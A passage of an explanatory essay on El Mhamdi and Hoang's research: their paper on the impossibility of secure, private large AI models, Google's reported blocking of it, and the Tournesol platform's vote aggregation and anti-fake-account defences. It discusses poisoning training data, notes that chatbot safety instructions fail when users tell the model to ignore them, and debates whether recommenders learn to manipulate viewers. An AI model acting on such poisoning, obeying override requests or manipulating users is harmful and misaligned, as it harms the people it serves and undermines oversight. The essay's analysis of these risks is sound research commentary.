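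The old argument still applies, since troll farms also exploit scores that reward attention. But the remedies differ, because a company can correct its own mistake if someone explains it well enough, while an attacker will look for a way around the correction and an owner who benefits from the harm may not want to correct it.

### The impossibility paper

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), the most technical statement of the newer view, argues that no one can build a large model that is both highly accurate and strongly secure, where "secure" means protecting people's private data and resisting data poisoning. Hoang and Guerraoui are among the eight co-authors, and a later revision covers ChatGPT and GPT-4.

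They start from three features of the training data. Most of it comes from unvetted users. For example, half the training data of PaLM, a Google language model, was social media conversations, and only 4% came from Wikipedia. The most accurate models also memorize much of their training data, and users differ widely in what they write. Training also depends on averaging, the step El Mhamdi tried to protect in his thesis. If nobody can compute such an average securely, they reason, nobody can securely train a large model either.

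The difficulty with the average shows up with ten users, one of whom is lying. Nine report −1 and one reports +1. If the odd one out is the liar, the honest average is −1. But the liar may be one of the nine, in which case the honest users are eight at −1 and one at +1, and their average is −7/9. The reports are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same answer, and that answer will be wrong by at least 1/9 in one of them. In general, with *f* liars among *N* users and honest reports up to a distance Δ from zero, no method can guarantee an error smaller than

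*f*Δ / (*N* − *f*).

El Mhamdi's earlier method, Krum, would return −1 here, which is right only if the unusual user is lying. Like the median, Krum resists liars in a way that can disadvantage an honest minority.

The paper predicts that Δ grows with the square root of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. With a trillion parameters and one liar per thousand users, the paper's calculation gives no guarantee that the squared error falls below a million. That corresponds to an error of about a thousand, while Δ in this example is a million, so the liars can shift the average by about a thousandth of Δ, roughly in proportion to their numbers. The theorem doesn't determine whether such a shift would produce dangerous answers, but an attacker who concentrated it on one topic might do a lot of damage.

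Their privacy result is more restrictive. Differential privacy requires that deleting one person's data barely changes the model. Ignoring some smaller factors, the squared error then grows at least like (*d*/*N*)², where *d* is the number of parameters and *N* is the number of users, so an accurate model needs far more users than parameters. The largest models of the time had trillions of parameters, far more than the world's population of about eight billion.

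These are worst-case limits, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that they extend from averages to language models. Their argument relies partly on a result that poisoned data can do as much harm as poisoned corrections, which researchers had proved only under assumptions, including convexity, that large neural networks don't satisfy. They also say that training can be made secure when most users are honest and their data are alike. The title "Impossible safety" is therefore too strong, but they make a good case that safety can't be guaranteed for very accurate models trained on everybody's unvetted data.

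The authors dismissed the safeguards of the time as "alchemical fixes". Human testers can't keep up with users, since 15% of each day's Google searches are new. Further training on a smaller, cleaner dataset improves behaviour but guarantees little. Hidden instructions telling a chatbot to behave well can fail when a user asks it to ignore them. The authors thought it more promising to train a model to recognize what people consider harmful, but they saw no reliable way to do it.

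Newer versions of these safeguards can't refute the theorems, which concern what a model learns rather than what a filter lets through. They can make the theorems matter less in practice if a filter stops most of the harmful answers that poisoned data would otherwise cause, but only experiments can show how often that happens. Solving the problem the theorems describe would require changing the data or accepting a less accurate model, which competition makes unattractive. To improve the data, the authors propose certifying who supplied them and collecting reliable human judgments about what algorithms should do, among other measures.

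### Google and the call for a moratorium

*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, reports that in January 2022 Google refused to let El Mhamdi, then a part-time employee, publish a critical paper on the security and privacy of the biggest models, almost certainly this one. Reviewers asked for substantial changes, but he refused and released the paper through École Polytechnique. He resigned from Google in 2023, citing in part "research censorship". In a footnote, the paper also attributes a long delay to Google's approval system.

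In the article, a Google spokesman speaks only generally about the company's commitment to responsible AI, so Google's reasons for wanting the changes remain unclear. Companies can have ordinary reasons to edit their employees' papers. But according to the article, a Google executive later warned of similar privacy violations in a presentation, which makes it hard to believe that the company thought the concern was baseless.

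El Mhamdi told the newspaper that the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded" its benefits, and called its release "premature deployment". The paper calls for regulators to presume that large models break the law until their developers show otherwise, as they do with medicines and aircraft. It also calls for a moratorium on deploying and selling them at scale. This position differs greatly from that of a book that found a compelling argument against fighting AI progress, although the moratorium would halt deployment rather than research. The well-known open letter of spring 2023 instead called for a six-month pause in *developing* powerful AI.

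These arguments do not depend on superintelligence. Hoang had already written that "intelligence" was an unhelpful concept, and that he preferred to ask how well an algorithm models the world and how far ahead it plans. The proposed moratorium covers any large model trained mostly on varied data from users, including YouTube's recommender.

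## Tournesol, collaborators and public uptake

El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted developers to train models on reliable human judgments about what algorithms should do. Hoang had by then co-founded Tournesol, a platform to collect such judgments. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) started from the principle that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data. They asked volunteers which YouTube videos deserve a wide audience, and made the answers that volunteers agreed to share available for anyone to use.

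### From comparisons to scores

A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider between them, towards 0 if the left one is far better and towards 100 if the right one is. By default she compares them only on whether algorithms should recommend them widely. Nine optional criteria include whether a video is reliable, clear, entertaining or likely to backfire. She can also rate her confidence in each answer from 0 to 3. Tournesol records how long she takes and how she moves the slider, which may help researchers distinguish hasty answers from considered ones that are closer to her volitions.

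Hoang and colleagues chose comparisons because people use rating scales differently. If very strict reviewers rate a mathematics video and lenient reviewers rate something else, the mathematics video may get a lower reliability score. Comparisons avoid this problem within one person's answers, and a model like the one in Nadia's example turns those answers into a score for each video the person has judged.

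The same difficulty arises when Tournesol combines different people's comparisons. Suppose Anna has compared only excellent lectures and Ben only poor ones. Nobody could tell from their answers that Anna's least favourite lecture is better than Ben's favourite. The software needs videos that both have judged, or a chain of other contributors whose comparisons link theirs.

*Tournesol* (2022), a technical paper that the team revised in September 2024 under the name *Solidago*, describes the scoring process in six steps. The software estimates how far to trust each account, then decides how much weight to give it on each video. It calculates each contributor's own scores and adjusts them to a common scale. Finally, it combines them and converts the result into the number visitors see.

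### Limiting one person's pull

Tournesol applies the lesson of El Mhamdi's thesis when it combines contributors' scores. If four honest contributors give a video 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a malicious one gives it 100, the mean jumps from 3 to 22.4, while the median stays at 3. Hoang and colleagues call the principle "one contributor, one unit force", meaning that an extreme answer moves the score no more than a moderate one on the same side. This also gives people less reason to lie. If the platform used the mean, someone who thought the video deserved a 4 could do better by answering 100.

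Tournesol doesn't use the plain median, however. It uses a regularised 20% quantile. A 20% quantile is roughly the score that only the lowest fifth of the answers fall below, and "regularised" means that the software also pulls every score gently towards a default value, so a video with a single enthusiastic supporter can't shoot to the top. In a simplified version with a default of 0 and equal weights, the methods compare as follows:

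| Contributors' ratings | Mean | Median | Regularised 20% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 3, 4, 100 | 22.4 | 3 | 2 |
| −100, 2, 3, 3, 4 | −17.6 | 3 | 0 |

The last row shows the drawback of the lower cut-off. With a 20% quantile, a contributor who wants a lower score has four times as much influence as one who wants a higher score, so one hostile account cancels out four honest ones and the score falls back to the default. A video therefore needs the support of about four-fifths of the weighted votes to do well, and about a fifth can block it, whether those votes come from a minority the video stigmatizes or from attackers.

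No such rule works if the attacker controls most of the accounts, and fake accounts are easy to create. Hoang and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 6 billion fake accounts in one year. In 2021 their main defence was a manually maintained list of trusted email domains, such as those of EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. They left Gmail off the list because anyone can open many accounts there. They admitted that this approach excluded most potential contributors.

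Their other defence was to let people vouch for each other. Each account with a trusted email address receives some vouching power, and an account without one needs enough vouches, weighted by that power, to be certified. A thousand fake accounts that vouch only for one another therefore gain nothing. The later version also accepts untrusted accounts, such as those with Gmail addresses, but limits their weight until somebody vouches for them.

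### Ten thousand users

By September 2024 Tournesol had over 10,000 active users, who had made 190,000 comparisons among 35,000 videos. That is about 19 comparisons per user and, since each comparison involves two videos, about 11 per video. Users had compared at most about one in 3,200 of the roughly 612 million possible pairs. Tournesol's model can work without a comparison of every pair, because if one video is rated above a second and the second above a third, it can infer that the first would probably be rated above the third.

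The averages may hide a lot of variation. In *Tournesol (English)*, an online discussion group, a user since January 2023 reported making about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos, around half of which nobody else had compared. This is one enthusiast's account, but it shows how little contributors' comparisons can overlap. The group also has details of a video ranked 209th of all time, which 47 contributors had compared 136 times. If all 47 counted equally, twelve determined opponents could lower its score to the default or below.

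People can see Tournesol's recommendations without contributing to them. Its browser extension places them on the YouTube home page, even for people without an account. The developers were still maintaining the extension on 7 May 2026, when they updated the Firefox version. By March 2025, 344 people had starred Tournesol's code on GitHub, a site for programmers, and 49 had copied it to make their own version. These figures are a rough measure of interest. They are respectable for a volunteer project, but tiny compared with YouTube, the platform Tournesol aims to change.

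YouTube has not adopted Tournesol's scores, and the extension is a way around that. Bluesky, another social network, lets outsiders supply recommendation algorithms and lets users choose which feed to read. Tournesol offers feeds there that, according to Télécom Paris, rely heavily on algorithms from Hoang's research. In 2019, Hoang and El Mhamdi described how anyone who wanted a different recommender would first have to persuade YouTube's board. Bluesky's design removes that obstacle, but it only helps people who already use Bluesky and look for a better feed.

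### Who built it

The 2021 white paper has sixteen authors. Six were at EPFL: Hoang, Dalia Papuc, Orfeas Liossatos, Anastasiia Kucherenko, Felix Grimberg and Sébastien Rouault. Louis Faucon, Aidan Jungo, Sergei Volodin, Isabela Constantin and Chris Vossen gave only the Tournesol association as their affiliation. The other five were elsewhere in the French-speaking academic world: Ben Crulis at the University of Tours, Mariame Tighanimine at a CNAM sociology laboratory in Paris, Vlad Nitu at INSA Lyon, Alexandre Maurer at UM6P in Morocco, and El Mhamdi at École Polytechnique.

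Co-writing a paper takes far more commitment than subscribing to a channel, so these names are among the better evidence of uptake. They are weaker evidence of persuasion, because while some of the sixteen may have come to the subject through Hoang or El Mhamdi, others may have already cared about it and found a convenient project. Most were also based a short walk from Hoang's office or already belonged to his association. Tighanimine, from a sociology laboratory, helped design the database. That involvement is more telling because El Mhamdi had complained that computer scientists and ethicists pass the hard questions back and forth.

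The companies PolyConseil and Kleis also contributed code to Tournesol, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*. Outside Tournesol, the clearest case of a French communicator taking up Hoang's argument is the YouTuber Jean-Lou Fourquet, who co-wrote *La dictature des algorithmes*.

### Journalists and teachers

Press attention began with *Le fabuleux chantier*, which was the subject of an Avis d'experts broadcast in April 2020. VentureBeat later interviewed Hoang about Tournesol, and he spoke openly about the hurdles it faced. The reporter connected the project to Mozilla's research into YouTube's odd suggestions. In one case, YouTube recommended a video about gun rights to someone who had watched one about software rights. El Mhamdi's best-known press appearance, in the New York Times in 2023, concerned his dispute with Google rather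 than Tournesol.

By 2026 Hoang was also writing for the public as Tournesol's executive director. In *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, he discussed the European Commission's action of 6 February 2026 against TikTok over addictive design, and a Californian lawsuit accusing Meta and YouTube of having "engineered addiction". Regulators and litigants were now pursuing a harm close to the one he had described for years. This isn't evidence that he persuaded them, since the Commission was enforcing the EU's Digital Services Act and many others had complained about addictive apps.

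Teaching provides better evidence that people use his explanations. Hoang presented Tournesol to a doctoral school as a possible "solution to AI ethics". A more independent example is Waag's *Science4All*, a page in a list of resources on algorithm literacy. The compilers recommend his channel as the deepest account of recommendation systems available in French. They summarize its main idea as follows: these systems optimize something, optimizing for engagement is a choice, and that choice has predictable harms. Hoang and El Mhamdi argued almost exactly this in 2019.

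The compilers also promise that viewers of his series on YouTube's algorithm will be able to "explain radicalisation pathways to a worried parent". After the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the claim about such pathways is the least supported part of the argument.

### Official bodies

The clearest official uptake of Tournesol came in March 2024, in a note for the Conseil national du numérique, France's advisory council on digital policy. *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (Alombert, 2024) cited Tournesol as empirical proof that recommendation can rest on citizens' judgments of quality rather than on clicks. Anne Alombert, a philosopher at the University of Paris 8 who was a member of the council, wanted the state to fund research on such systems and force large platforms to open up to them, as France had forced France Télécom to open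 its copper telephone lines to competitors.

Her footnotes on the harm cite sources such as Amnesty International, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, French newspapers and the council's own 2022 report on the attention economy. None of the 34 footnotes cites a book or paper by Hoang or El Mhamdi, though one links to Tournesol's website. She apparently didn't need the two men to convince her that recommendation algorithms were a problem, but she took from Tournesol a working example of the remedy, which she described at greater length than the other examples she named.

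The Tournesol association also signed *For Algorithmic Pluralism!*, an op-ed published in Le Monde on 25 September 2024 demanding that social networks let users choose their own recommendation and moderation systems, including ones supplied by third parties. Other signatories included the heads of Radio France, Arte and Arcep, the French telecoms regulator. Alombert, the council's two co-presidents and its secretary general signed too, so the note and the op-ed are best counted as one network's interest in Tournesol rather than two independent discoveries. The op-ed bases its case on pluralism and open markets, and never mentions alignment.

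Another signatory was the engineer Arthur Grimonpont, whose book *Algocratie, la tyrannie des algorithmes* (Actes Sud, 2022) calls on readers to resist the power of algorithms and sketches a "démocratie de l'information". It covers a similar subject to *La dictature des algorithmes* and has a subtitle close to that title, but it came out sixteen months earlier, and the publisher's description doesn't mention Hoang. The shared signature and similar wording are weak evidence of Hoang's influence, since they are what one would expect from two people worried about the same thing, whether or not either had read the other.

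Hoang also has a seat on Orange's AI ethics committee. This recognition lets him present his views inside a large company, an opportunity most critics of algorithms don't get, but it doesn't by itself show that Orange has changed a product because of him.

### Whose judgment, and is it any use?

Those 190,000 comparisons came from volunteers who weren't chosen to represent the French or any other population. The trust rules add a second filter by favouring people with an address at a recognized institution or friends who can vouch for them. A good method of combining votes can limit the damage from dishonest voters, but it can't supply the opinions of people who never vote. Tournesol acknowledges in an appeal to users of its extension that the research needs "a very large panel of citizens".

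Contributors also choose which videos to compare, and the Solidago paper acknowledges that they mostly choose good ones. This is fine for finding an excellent lecture with few views, but much less useful for addressing the harms that made Hoang and El Mhamdi call the problem urgent, because a database with few hateful or anti-vaccine videos offers little guidance on what to demote.

In the same paper, the team acknowledged that it had collected no feedback from users. Like Nadia's video site, Tournesol therefore had a measure but no direct evidence of how well it tracked what people want. The pair's work on Goodhart's law applies to Tournesol too, even if considered comparisons are probably a better measure than clicks. A trial could test the recommendations cheaply by giving some volunteers Tournesol's picks and others YouTube's, then asking both groups a month later which videos they were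 glad to have watched.

Tournesol is also open to the charge of paternalism, because contributors judge what algorithms should recommend to everyone, not what they would enjoy themselves. Nadia may be shown mathematics videos because a few thousand strangers think they should be recommended. This objection is weak for now, since she has to install the extension, she can read the criteria, and YouTube already ranks videos by somebody's values without showing her what they are. But Hoang and his colleagues hoped for much more than an extension, writing that Tournesol could become "the essential foundation for any safe and ethical large-scale algorithm". They also wanted to restore the influence of bodies such as the press, teachers and health officials, whose role in deciding which messages to spread had passed to the platforms. If YouTube adopted the scores for everyone, Nadia could no longer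 choose to ignore them.

Alombert proposes a solution that keeps most of the benefit. She imagines many recommenders, run by newspapers, parties, universities or groups of jazz lovers, and people would choose among them as they choose between the conservative *Le Figaro* and the communist *L'Humanité*. Tournesol would be one of them. The drawback is that people who distrust vaccines could pick a recommender that matches their views, and Hoang's hope of using recommendations to save lives depended on reaching those people.

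A commenter on *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a post on the English-language forum LessWrong, raised a more technical objection, questioning whether YouTube's algorithm has any incentive to manipulate people. The commenter pointed out that developers usually score a predictive model on past data, which the model can't affect. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for making its predictions come true, and the model may even score better if it ignores its influence on viewers. The respondent conceded that the danger is greater with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, but cited a paper on a recommender of this type that had been tried on YouTube.

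The commenter is right about a single round of training, but a similar result can emerge more slowly over many rounds. If a company retrains its model every week on viewers' latest reactions, each version influences the next one's training data. Viewers' tastes can then drift towards whatever is easiest to predict, even though no version gained anything from pushing them there.
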